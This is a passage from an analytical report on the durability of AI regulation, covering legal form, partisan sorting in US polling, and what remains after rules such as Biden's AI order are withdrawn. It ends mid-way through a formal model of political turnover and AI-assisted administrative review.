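The second is that a rule can remain formally in force after it has stopped having any effect. In 1986 President Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 executive orders at once, which the White House called obsolete or inactive. They make up about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's data, and until that day they all counted as surviving policies. A computing threshold for AI models could become obsolete within a few years and stay on the books for decades, so the historical rates probably overstate how long an AI rule will matter.

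### Legal form and Canada's lapsed bill

*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) compares the legal forms of rules on governments' use of AI. It distinguishes rules that let the state keep track of its own systems from rules that let an affected person challenge a decision. In the United States, a December 2020 requirement that federal agencies list their uses of AI outlasted two changes of president. A 2024 memorandum added the rights to be told about AI, to opt out, to have a human review the decision and to appeal. Its replacement in April 2025 kept the lists, human oversight and appeals, but dropped the rights to be told and to opt out.

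Canada tried to govern AI through both an executive directive and a statute. A Treasury Board directive, which the executive can amend without Parliament, gives people some recourse when federal departments automate decisions. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the government introduced in 2022 as part of a larger privacy package, would have put duties on private companies. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and the parliamentary session ended, although it had not been voted down and no opposing party had taken office.

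From these cases and the European one, Gaikwad and colleagues conclude that statutes are slow but durable, that executive protections for individuals are fast but revocable, and that the form of an instrument "decides how long a protection lasts". Their evidence supports a weaker claim. The American lists survived one change of president on an executive order alone. Congress also required them by statute from December 2022, before the second change, so their survival is little evidence of which form lasts longer. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act, a statute, in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect. The EU's high-risk duties were also statutory when legislators postponed them.

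Canada's experience shows that a government waiting for a bill, the more durable form, has no rule in the meantime and may never get one. An imaginary directive that starts at once and has a 10% chance of withdrawal each year will be in force for about 6.5 of the first ten years on average. An imaginary bill has a 40% chance of passing, takes three years to pass, and then has a 2% chance of repeal each year. It will be in force for only about 2.6 of those ten years on average, even though it is much more durable once enacted. A scenario in which a government is "working on a law" should therefore include a version in which the law never passes.

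### The checklist applied to three rules

The table below applies seven questions to Biden's Executive Order 14110, SB 53 and the AI Act. The answers describe each rule as it stood when it was adopted, because later answers would reflect what happened to it.

| Question | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | SB 53 (2025) | EU AI Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is its legal form? | Executive order | State statute | EU regulation, directly binding in every member state |
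| Who must agree to repeal it? | The president | Both chambers and the governor; Congress and the president could override it | Commission, Parliament and a weighted majority of member states |
| How large and broad was the coalition behind it? | One president, facing a Republican House | Democratic governor and legislature, with support from the developer Anthropic | 523 votes to 46 in Parliament, and all 27 governments |
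| Who gains from keeping it? | Agencies and safety researchers, with little influence on a Republican president | Developers that already publish safety plans; state officials | Certifiers, standards bodies and consumer groups |
| Who has already paid to comply? | Almost nobody | Large developers, which had safety frameworks before the law | Some companies, while others waited |
| Does it expire or start in stages? | No expiry date; reporting regulation unfinished | No expiry date; main duties began three months after signing | No expiry date; duties start in stages over three years |
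| Does it need public money? | Yes, from agencies' existing budgets | Little, because companies do most of the work | Yes, for the AI Office and authorities in every country |

An estimate should start with who can repeal the rule, then consider whether the other answers would make those people hesitate. The answers shouldn't be added up into a score, because one can outweigh all the others. For example, a generous budget does little to protect a rule that a single opponent can end.

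On this reading, the AI Act should last longest, followed by California's SB 53 and then, far behind, the executive order. The executive order did end first, after 448 days, and the other two were still law in December 2026. That doesn't show which of the two will last longer. The AI Act is harder to repeal, but its legislators postponed several of its duties after less than two years, while SB 53 came into force on time. So far, SB 53 has been more reliable for a company that needs to know its obligations in a particular year.

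Studies of amendment help explain this. The AI Act had the broadest coalition of the three and the longest list of compromises, a combination that Maltzman and Shipan's findings associate with early change. SB 53 had a narrower coalition and much less content to reopen. Three rules are too few to confirm a theory, and anyone who ranks them now already knows what happened to them. A fairer test would be to fill in the table for New York's RAISE Act before it takes effect in January 2027 and return to it two years later.

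The comparison suggests an eighth question, whether the duty has begun. When the Commission proposed its amendments in November 2025, the duties for developers of general-purpose models had applied for three months and kept their dates, while the high-risk duties, which had not begun, were delayed. Colorado replaced its law before it took effect, and Congress repealed the tax on health plans before it began. The European case proves little alone, because only duties that have not begun can be delayed, but Colorado and Congress could also have repealed rules already in force. A long preparation period gives companies time to comply, but it also gives their lobbyists time to argue against the rule.

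Because the answer can differ within one law, a planner should apply the checklist separately to each provision that affects the plan.

### Whether a durable AI rule is desirable

Durability can also be a drawback, because a rule about a fast-changing technology can outlive its usefulness. Gaikwad and colleagues cite the "evidence dilemma" described in the *International AI Safety Report*. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

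A small model shows when the objection holds. Suppose a rule costs 1 unit a year and initially brings benefits of 2 units a year, which halve every two years as the technology changes. After two years, the benefits equal the cost. Repealing the rule then leaves a total gain of about 0.9 units, while keeping it for the full ten years leaves a loss of about 4.4 units.

If officials can revise the rule every two years and restore its original benefits, it gains about 4.4 units over ten years, minus the cost of four revisions. A lasting duty is therefore valuable if officials can update its details, but harmful if it locks in details that go out of date. The model also leaves out how the expectation of repeal affects investment. A testing firm that expects repeal in two years won't hire specialists or buy computers, so the rule may never bring the benefits it would have if people had trusted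 it to last.

The history of the AI Act gives each side some support. The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added them after ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations. If they had finished sooner, the EU would have had a very durable law with a large gap. On the other hand, the 2026 postponement happened mostly because the standards were late and companies wanted relief, not because the duties were outdated. Both reasons would have applied even if the technology had changed more slowly.

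Existing rules can be revised in different ways. The Commission can change the AI Act's computing threshold for the strictest model duties without a new law, although Parliament and the member states can object. Under SB 53, a state department reviews the law's definitions every year from 2027 and recommends updates, but only the legislature can enact them. Trump's order of June 2026 delegates the most, because it lets an intelligence official choose which models are covered.

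The faster a rule can be revised, the more easily a hostile government can make it ineffective. A Commission that wanted fewer duties could propose a threshold so high that hardly any model met it, and the Act would still be in force. A scenario should therefore record who can change a rule's details as well as who can repeal it. If the same official can do both, the rule will last only as long as that official and any successor want it to have an effect.

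## Testing whether AI safety divides people by party

A scenario in which AI rules change with the party in power assumes that Democrats and Republicans want different rules. Of the twelve decisions in the American record from 2023 to 2026, only two followed a change of party control, although Democratic governors signed every binding state law for frontier developers. Polls, bills and campaign spending are a second way to test that assumption. They also show whether the parties are moving apart, which matters more for a scenario set in 2030 than where they stood in 2024.

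### Sorting and polarisation

Partisan sorting is the process by which people's positions on an issue come to line up with their party. Polarisation is a movement of opinion towards the extremes. In an imaginary town with two parties of 50 voters each, half of each party supports a law on testing AI models and half opposes it. Some years later, 45 voters in one party support the law and only five in the other do. Total support is unchanged and nobody's view has become more extreme, but whether the town has the law can now depend on which party wins an election.

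Voters, politicians and donors can divide by party at different speeds. Politicians matter most for a scenario because they make the rules, and voters often follow their lead on technical subjects. Politicians still have a good deal of freedom to change position on AI, because voters give it low priority and a change risks few votes. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI came last of 13 issues that people said they cared about.

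### What voters think

The broadest recent poll with a party breakdown comes from the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, which interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. In that poll, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", including majorities of both parties (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll from the week before on how serious the risks are. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, covered priorities and the president. ScienceBlog reported a 2026 survey on whether the government had done enough.

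Two earlier polls are useful here. In June 2024, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked voters about a "careful controlled approach", according to Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI*. In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) asked 5,023 adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited.

| Date | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Variation that party accounts for | Source |
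|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Favour a careful, controlled approach | 75% | 75% | 0% | Tech Newsday |
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% | 0% | Pew Research Center |
| 2026 | Government has done too little | 77% | 53% | 6% | ScienceBlog |
| September 2026 | Put safety before innovation | 80% | 73% | 1% | *Trump and AI* |
| September 2026 | Risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 6% | YouGov |
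| September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 5% | Labow |
| September 2026 | Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI policy | 86% | 18% | 46% | *Trump and AI* |

The fifth column shows how much of the variation in people's answers party accounts for. If the two parties are the same size, this share is d²/(4p(1 − p)), where d is the gap between the parties' percentages and p is their average, both written as fractions. For the pace of AI, it is 0.22²/(4 × 0.65 × 0.35), or about 5%. Even with a 22-point gap, "too fast" is the best guess for a voter of either party.

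The gap between the parties depends most on how the question is worded. Democrats and Republicans nearly agree on general priorities, differ by more than 20 points on how urgent the problem is, and divide sharply when the question names Trump. Questions about the government can have the same effect without naming him. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively (The Next Web, 2026). Many respondents were probably judging the new administration.

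The table can't prove that the gap grew between 2024 and 2026, because the wordings differ. YouGov provides better evidence because it compares answers from two dates. According to its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who worried about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. These are ideological groups, not parties, but most American liberals vote Democratic and most conservatives vote Republican.

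A national figure can stay steady while groups within it move in opposite directions. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, the same share as in 2023. Over that period, the share rose from 42% to 55% among people under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Younger voters lean Democratic, so some of the sorting by party may come from these changes by age.

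Large majorities also limit how far voters can have sorted by party. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It also found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development". If Republicans made up 30% of the sample, and everyone in the 14% who didn't support the standards was a Republican, a majority of Republicans (16 out of 30) would still have supported them. The AI publication Transformer likewise led its report on a 2028 election poll, conducted with PF Global, with the finding that voters want a president who backs a slowdown. A national majority of that kind is weak evidence of how far apart the parties are.

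Neither party has yet won the public's trust on AI. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in early March 2026, 20% thought Republicans handled AI better and 19% chose Democrats. The Washington Times (2026) reports that 33% considered both parties inadequate. In the AP-NORC poll six months later, 23% favored Democrats and 21% Republicans, a difference well within the margin of error, while 39% trusted neither. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, add that only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better on AI.

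### What politicians do

Votes in Congress are poor evidence of whether AI divides the parties, because few have dealt with AI alone. The House approved the moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill that was mainly about taxes and spending. Every Democrat who voted opposed the bill, but that doesn't show how they viewed the moratorium. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had. When senators voted on the moratorium separately, they removed it by 99–1.

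The main bills on frontier AI have had sponsors from both parties. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory federal testing of advanced models in September 2025. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026), a Democratic congresswoman, describes introducing the FRONTIER Act with the Republican Jay Obernolte. Her essay also presents Democrats as the party that will deliver AI rules, even as she seeks Republican votes for her bill.

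In their 2024 platform, the clearest partisan document, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order and accused it of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI development. That complaint concerns bias and speech more than dangerous capabilities. A scenario writer can therefore expect rules on discrimination by AI to follow party lines more closely than rules on cyber-attacks.

Democrats began to campaign on technology in earnest in 2026. Mills and Curi (2026), in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*, report that mentions of technology by 21 possible Democratic presidential candidates nearly quadrupled between January and mid-October, based on nearly 30,000 social media posts. The research firm Upswing did the count for Reset Tech, a nonprofit that campaigns for regulation. The count measured how often candidates mentioned technology, not their positions on it. Mentions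 in press releases clustered around data centres and phone bans in schools, and a candidate can oppose a local data centre without having a view on testing frontier models.

Republicans are more openly divided. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, told listeners in November 2025 that AI companies would use workers until they had robots and then "toss you aside like trash" (Fortune, 2025). Meanwhile, the White House was promoting AI as a way to raise productivity. A Trump adviser told Fortune that governors were the leading Republicans most worried about a backlash, and Mills and Curi name Florida's Ron DeSantis as one of the loudest supporters of state regulation. Republican voters share some of this unease. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of them approved of Trump's work as president but only 40% approved of his AI policy. Most of the rest were unsure, so politicians on either side could still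 persuade them.

### The rival political committees

Political committees can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections if they stay independent of the candidates. One such committee, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman helped fund it, and it backs candidates who favour light national rules over separate state laws. Two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up its main rival, Public First, to support candidates who want stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave Public First $20 million in February 2026.

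Both networks have separate arms for Democrats and Republicans, so their donors are paying for influence in both parties. Donors who expected AI regulation to become one party's issue would have spent their money supporting or opposing that party.

The 2026 results don't show which side spent better. Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act and a leading target of the industry's spending, lost the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress. He had several strong rivals, so the spending may not have decided the race. Trahan argues that candidates who promised AI rules won in November, but Democrats gained seats for many reasons, and she has an interest in this explanation. Bores's defeat suggests how the money may slow sorting by party. If Democrats who write AI laws lose primaries, others will be more cautious about writing them, whatever the party's voters think.

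### The case for party sorting

One explanation for all this is that AI is becoming a partisan issue, with Democrats as the party of regulation. YouGov's figures for liberals, the Democratic candidates' messages and the signatures on state laws all support this explanation. The history of climate change does too, since that issue was much less partisan at first than it is now.

In his 1988 presidential campaign, George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised to fight the greenhouse effect. In 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 to oppose any climate treaty that bound the United States but set no limits for developing countries. Gallup's surveys in the late 1990s found that just under half of each party's supporters thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats and about two-fifths of Republicans thought so. Congress passed its largest climate law in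 2022 with no Republican votes. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Obama, withdrew under Trump, rejoined under Biden and withdrew again under Trump.

The 95–0 vote in 1997 suggests that the Senate's 99–1 vote on AI may not reflect a lasting consensus. Senators agreed in 1997 on what to reject, but their parties still moved apart over what to do instead. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied news coverage of climate change and found that messages from prominent Democrats became common and helped push Republican voters towards scepticism. If AI follows the same course, the campaign messages of 2026 could create opposition among Republicans who currently share the concern about AI.

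Republican politicians have fewer local reasons to defend the AI industry than they had to defend coal and oil in debates over climate change. Fossil fuel companies employ many people in Republican states, while most leading AI developers have their headquarters in California, a Democratic state. Data centres have also angered neighbours in both Republican and Democratic areas.

The sorting explanation would be weaker if a Republican-led state passed binding duties for frontier developers, or if a federal statute passed with many votes from each party. A future YouGov survey would also count against it if the gap between liberals and conservatives was shrinking while a Republican was still president.

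### The case for a lasting divide inside both parties

Another explanation is that each party contains supporters and critics of the industry, and policy changes when one group gains more influence than the other. The best evidence is the change in federal policy in 2026, which came without an election. The Week's *AI* collects commentary that attributes the change mainly to the Mythos model, to other countries writing their own rules, and to David Sacks losing his post as Trump's AI adviser in March. Sacks's reported call to Trump before the cancelled signing in May suggests that a faction can keep some influence after losing an office.

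Democrats are also divided, as Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and Hochul's changes to the RAISE Act showed. Both governors lead states whose economies benefit from technology or finance.

Genetically modified food shows that an issue can go for years without dividing people by party. A 2016 Pew survey found that about two-fifths of each party's supporters thought such food was worse for health than other food. In July of that year Vermont began to require labels, and within weeks Congress overrode its law with a more flexible national standard. Obama signed the statute, the Trump administration wrote the detailed regulation in 2018, and most companies had to comply from January 2022, under Biden. The national labeling requirement survived two changes of party in the White House, and was shaped mainly by Vermont's law and the food industry's wish for a single standard.

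Leading politicians seldom campaigned on genetically modified food, so voters had little reason to connect it with a party. AI was in a similar position in 2024. Presidential hopefuls have since taken up AI, so the comparison now gives less reason to expect that the issue will stay nonpartisan. Clearer Thinking found no significant effect of political alignment on people's overall concern about AI, but that may be changing.

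Repeated party-line votes on bills that deal only with AI would be the best evidence against a lasting divide within the parties. The case for such a divide would also weaken if Republican critics such as DeSantis stopped raising the issue, or if Democrats close to the industry stopped opposing strict bills.

### The case for thermostatic opinion

In 1995 the political scientist Christopher Wlezien proposed that the public behaves like a thermostat, asking for less when government does more than people want and for more when it does less. He wrote this as R = P* − P, where P* is the level of policy the public wants, P is the actual level and R is the demand for more. If P* does not change, every increase in P lowers R by the same amount. Wlezien found this pattern in American opinion on defence spending and on a group of social programmes.

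The thermostatic theory predicts that demand for AI rules fell after Biden's order and rose after Trump revoked it. Events in autumn 2026 seem to fit this prediction. After twenty months of mostly looser federal policy, Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* (2026) reported wide dissatisfaction with the government, and the White House responded with a voluntary accord. The rise in worry among liberals since 2023 could also be a reaction to deregulation, so either the thermostatic theory or party sorting could explain that poll result.

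The longer series barely supports the theory. Pew's measure of concern rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, before Biden signed his order and while ChatGPT was spreading. It was 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. The slight fall and recovery are in the predicted direction but are too small to distinguish from sampling error. The large jump followed a change in the technology, which in Wlezien's terms raised P*. Concern is also an imperfect measure of R, because a worried person may still distrust the government to write the rules.

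Low attention is another difficulty, since people cannot react to a policy they haven't noticed. Attention could rise quickly, though. In a conversation that The Argument published, the pollsters expected a crisis to make AI matter more to voters. They compared it with abortion, where earlier polls had not shown how strongly people would react once the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right.

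A thermostat can work without producing reversals. Suppose the public wants strictness of 2 on the four-level scale, the current level is 0, and each year the government closes half of the gap. Strictness rises to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, never passing 2. If the government instead responds to the previous year's gap, strictness goes to 1, 2, 2.5 and 2.5, then falls to 2.25 in the fifth year and 2 in the sixth. The delay causes both the overshoot and the later loosening. Such delays are likely because legislation is slow, so a writer who uses this explanation has to state how long the government takes to respond.

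The clearest test will come after a strict federal law takes effect. If the share of people who want more regulation then stays the same or rises, and no new incident explains it, that will be strong evidence against the thermostat explanation.

### What each explanation implies for a scenario

| | Party sorting | Divide inside both parties | Thermostatic opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| When policy reverses | Soon after a change of president or majority | At any time, often after an incident or a change of advisers | After policy has moved well past what the public wants |
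| Direction | Tighter under Democrats, looser under Republicans | Towards whichever faction persuades the leader | Back towards the public's preferred level |
| Size of later swings | Large for as long as control alternates | Irregular, and often limited to one rule | Smaller each time, unless the technology changes what people want |
| What to watch | Party-line votes on AI bills; the party gap on a repeated question | Appointments, primaries and reported incidents | The share who say regulation has gone too far or not far enough |

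Different explanations can hold for different people at the same time. By late 2026 Democratic politicians were converging on a critical view of the industry, while Republican politicians were not converging on any view. A Democratic victory therefore predicts tighter rules better than a Republican victory predicts looser ones. A scenario with a Democratic president and Congress can assume some tightening by default, though industry money and cautious governors may limit it. A scenario with a Republican president needs at least two versions, because Trump's second administration has already both tightened and loosened policy. The writer should choose between those versions based on who advises the president and what AI systems have recently done, and should put both into the story before the policy changes.

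## What remains after a rule or institution is withdrawn

Some effects of a rule can outlast its repeal, and a scenario writer would miss them by copying back the situation from before the rule existed. If a country had no rule in 2023, adopted one in 2024 and repealed it in 2025, the government may still employ the people it hired and use the tests they wrote, and companies remember how officials treated them. These remnants affect how quickly the government can act if it changes its mind.

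### Hysteresis

Hysteresis is the persistence of an effect after its cause has gone. When a policy has such lasting effects, undoing it does not restore the earlier state. The term comes from the study of magnetism. Iron inside an electric coil becomes magnetic when current flows and stays partly magnetic when the current stops.

Hysteresis occurs when withdrawing a rule does not fully reverse its effects. For example, if a government introduces a rule and later withdraws it, the number of officials who can test an AI model may not return to its earlier level. A chart of the rule's strictness alone cannot show this. Hysteresis differs from path dependence, which in Page's definition is about whether the order of events matters.

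| Channel | What can outlast the rule | What wears it away |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and test methods | People who can test a model, and the tests they wrote | Resignations; new models that outgrow the tests |
| Agencies under new names | Offices, budgets and agreements with companies | New missions and managers |
| Reports and standards | Published texts that anyone can use or cite | Official revisions; age |
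| Company practices | Safety frameworks and reporting systems | Cost-cutting and competition |
| Contracts | Clauses that bind until the contract ends | Expiry and renegotiation |
| Copies by other governments | Laws modelled on the withdrawn rule | Repeal or preemption of each copy |
| Expectations | Companies' doubts that the next rule will last | Years in which rules stay in force |

The first six remnants usually make a later rule easier to introduce, and the last makes it harder. These remnants matter even when a repeal succeeds, unlike policy feedback, in which a rule creates its own defenders and so helps prevent repeal.

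### The US AI Safety Institute

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed his executive order. It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, and Congress allotted it up to $10 million for 2024. The first director, Elizabeth Kelly, took charge in February 2024. In August the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart then tested Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published the results in November and December, about a year after the institute was announced.

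The institute, which the Commerce Department had set up and Congress had funded, stayed open after Trump revoked Biden's order. Kelly left in February 2025. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, and complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre remained responsible for making voluntary agreements with developers and testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Lutnick also told it to evaluate foreign models and to oppose foreign regulation that burdened American companies.

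Renaming the centre changed its work less than the announcement suggested. CAISI published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026, both of which Senator Budd's office (2026) cites as proof of the centre's value. In early May 2026 it also signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). CIO Dive reports that NIST later took down the announcement of these agreements, which doesn't cancel them but makes them harder for outsiders to follow.

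CAISI lost more in 2026 than in 2025. In April the administration hired a director and dismissed him within days. On 2 June Trump signed the order seeking early access to frontier models. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that the order gave CAISI no role, although the centre had been testing models since the Biden years. The Federal Register text requires the agencies in charge only to consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought assessments might still build on CAISI's earlier evaluations.

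A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a White House fight over who would review models and how much the public would see. Some Republicans in Congress defended the centre, and Senator Ted Budd asked the White House on 26 June to let it publish again. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee had just approved Jay Obernolte's bill to give the centre a statutory basis and authorise its funding.

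In July the next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, leaving the agency without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By October the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change followed the government's adoption of "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Some experts quoted in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) call the new term more aspirational than accurate.

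Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, describes a plan for three senior CAISSI officials to report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Reuters also notes that the centre has a role in the administration's testing framework, despite its absence from the June order.

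Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the centre's staff were reporting informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics fear that the White House will soften findings that embarrass the industry, while others expect the centre to gain influence and money. An unfavourable public report on an American model would be good evidence that the critics are wrong.

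The centre's budget is still $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Assuming an experienced tester costs $250,000 a year including overheads, the budget would pay for 40 testers and leave nothing for computing time.

| Capacity | End of 2024 | November 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with developers | Two | Three more signed in May 2026 | Survived and grew |
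| Ability to test models | Joint tests with Britain | DeepSeek evaluation as late as May 2026 | Survived, with departures |
| Budget | $10 million | $10 million | Survived without growing |
| Public results | Reports on named models | Publication stopped | Lost |
| Permanent director | Yes | No | Lost |
| Independence from the White House | Reported to the Commerce Department | Informally reports to the White House | Reduced |
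| National security testing across agencies | New taskforce led by the institute | Classified process under the Treasury and security agencies | Rebuilt under other leadership |

Some losses are harder to repair than others. One instruction could restart publication if the staff and their results are still there, but finding and training a replacement for an experienced tester may take a year. The public also has little access to the new system. The White House finished its testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished in September. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) found the same a month later and adds that it was unclear which models the framework covered.

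### Other remnants of Biden's order

The federal requirement to report large training runs left little behind. The Commerce Department ran a pilot survey of companies in early 2024 but never finished the regulation that would have required regular reports. After Trump revoked the executive order behind the requirement, the government had no continuing record of who was training the largest models or how they protected them.

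The rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations outlasted the rule, because California's SB 53 uses the same number to define a very large model. Biden's order had also required developers to tell the federal government where their computing clusters were. SB 53 does not require this, so the federal government lost that information. In June 2026 federal agencies had to start again with a different definition, based on a classified test of cyber abilities.

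Biden's order also required NIST to write a guide to the risks of generative AI, which NIST published in July 2024. A 2025 Texas law offers a company a defence if it discovers a violation through its own review and substantially follows the latest version of this guide or another recognised framework. The guide therefore gained legal weight from a Republican legislature even though the Democratic order behind it had been revoked. Because the defence refers to the latest version, a federal revision could also change what companies in Texas need to do to qualify for it.

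Older statutes protected some of NIST's work when Biden's order was revoked. The notes reproduced by Counsel Stack list the order under the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The same Act added a section on AI standards to NIST's governing law, and the revocation did not change that section.

The rules for federal agencies' own use of AI survived in altered form. In March 2024 the White House budget office told agencies to appoint chief AI officers and, by that December, to apply minimum safeguards to AI that affected people's rights or safety. Trump's order of 23 January 2025 required a revision. The new memorandum, issued that April, kept the chief AI officers, testing before use and impact assessments, but dropped some of the rights of affected people. It also gave agencies until April 2026 to apply the safeguards, about 16 months after the original deadline, though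 agencies that had met that deadline had already done much of the work.

Contracts can likewise keep a policy in effect after its repeal. One of Trump's orders of July 2025 requires federal contracts for language models to include clauses that could make vendors pay for breaking the order's principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, according to HSToday. If a later president revokes the order, the clauses in existing contracts will still bind vendors until the contracts expire or someone changes them.

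### Companies' doubts about the next rule

A company that pays to comply with a rule and then sees it repealed has reason to wait next time. Suppose preparing early for a new rule costs $1 million and preparing in a hurry costs $3 million. Waiting costs, on average, $3 million times the chance that the rule will take effect and last, so the company should prepare early only if that chance is above one third. If the repeal of an earlier rule lowers the company's estimate of that chance from 50% to 25%, it will wait. The same legal text then produces less compliance than it would have before the repeal.

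The US record gives only weak evidence that this has happened. Almost no company had spent much on Biden's reporting duty, and three more developers signed testing agreements after its repeal, though voluntary agreements place little burden on them. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's "seesaw approach" has given regulators and industry whiplash, but it doesn't survey companies. Its best example is from ten days after Trump signed the June order for voluntary cooperation, when the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to direct Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. Agencies could not yet have set up the new testing process. A company could reasonably conclude that cooperating under one policy would not protect it from another.

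### Slow building and fast dismantling

A government can dismiss a testing team quickly, but to build one it must find specialists, obtain security clearances for them, buy computing time and persuade companies to share unreleased models. Much of what the team knows is not in its documents. A written test remains usable after its author leaves, but somebody still has to adapt it to the next model and recognise misleading results. This is harder in AI than in slower-moving fields, because a test that nobody updates may be too easy for new models within a year.

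The administration made fast cuts to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian agency that protects American networks, and then gave it new work. According to the Brennan Center, the administration reduced the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The June 2026 order then made the agency jointly responsible for the new tests, with 60 days to set them up. The order also directed the government's personnel office to expand its hiring of cybersecurity specialists, the kind of people the government had recently let go. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology told CIO Dive that the government was now facing the consequences of the cuts.

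A government can rebuild a withdrawn institution faster if people and facilities outside government can do some of the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as independent assessors, since they already have secure facilities, technical staff and contracts with the Defense Department. If former officials move to such centres, their agency loses them but the country can still draw on their knowledge. If they move to AI developers, the government may find it harder to use that knowledge independently of those companies.

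### Repeals that lead to stronger rules elsewhere

A repeal can also leave parts of a country with stricter rules than before. In December 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission repealed its net neutrality rules, which had stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic. California passed its own law nine months later and banned some practices that the federal rules had left to case-by-case review. The commission had tried to forbid such state laws, but a federal appeals court struck down that ban in 2019. The court reasoned that the commission could not stop states from regulating in an area where it had disclaimed its own power to regulate.

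AI policy has a similar weakness, because a federal government without its own rule has less to override the states with. In its June 2026 fact sheet, the White House listed among its achievements the removal of Biden's AI policies and the December 2025 order aimed at the costs of differing state laws. By then, California and New York had filled part of the gap.

It is harder to show that the repeal caused the state laws. California's legislature had passed SB 1047 before Trump took office, and SB 53 grew out of that bill's veto. Biden's order had not prevented states from legislating, so California might well have acted without the repeal, though the repeal gave supporters of state laws another argument. A writer who wants a repeal to provoke stricter rules elsewhere should therefore check whether another government already has a bill and a majority to pass it.

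### A model of what successors inherit

The remnants described so far are mostly useful to a government that wants to regulate again. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) examines one that can be misused. The paper models governments that use AI to help make administrative decisions and build a review system around it, which passes each action or flags it for challenge. The system is meant to catch unlawful decisions, but a later government can submit repeated drafts, learn what passes, and use that knowledge to weaken democratic checks while appearing to obey the law.

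The model has three stages. A government first inherits or sets safeguards, then chooses how widely to use the system, and finally hands it to a successor who is autocratic with probability δ. Let x be the share of official decisions that go through AI-assisted review and s the degree to which the review follows fixed, repeatable criteria. In the paper's main version, the chance that an autocratic successor succeeds by working within the procedures is

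p = 1 − exp(−(μ₀ + ηxs)),

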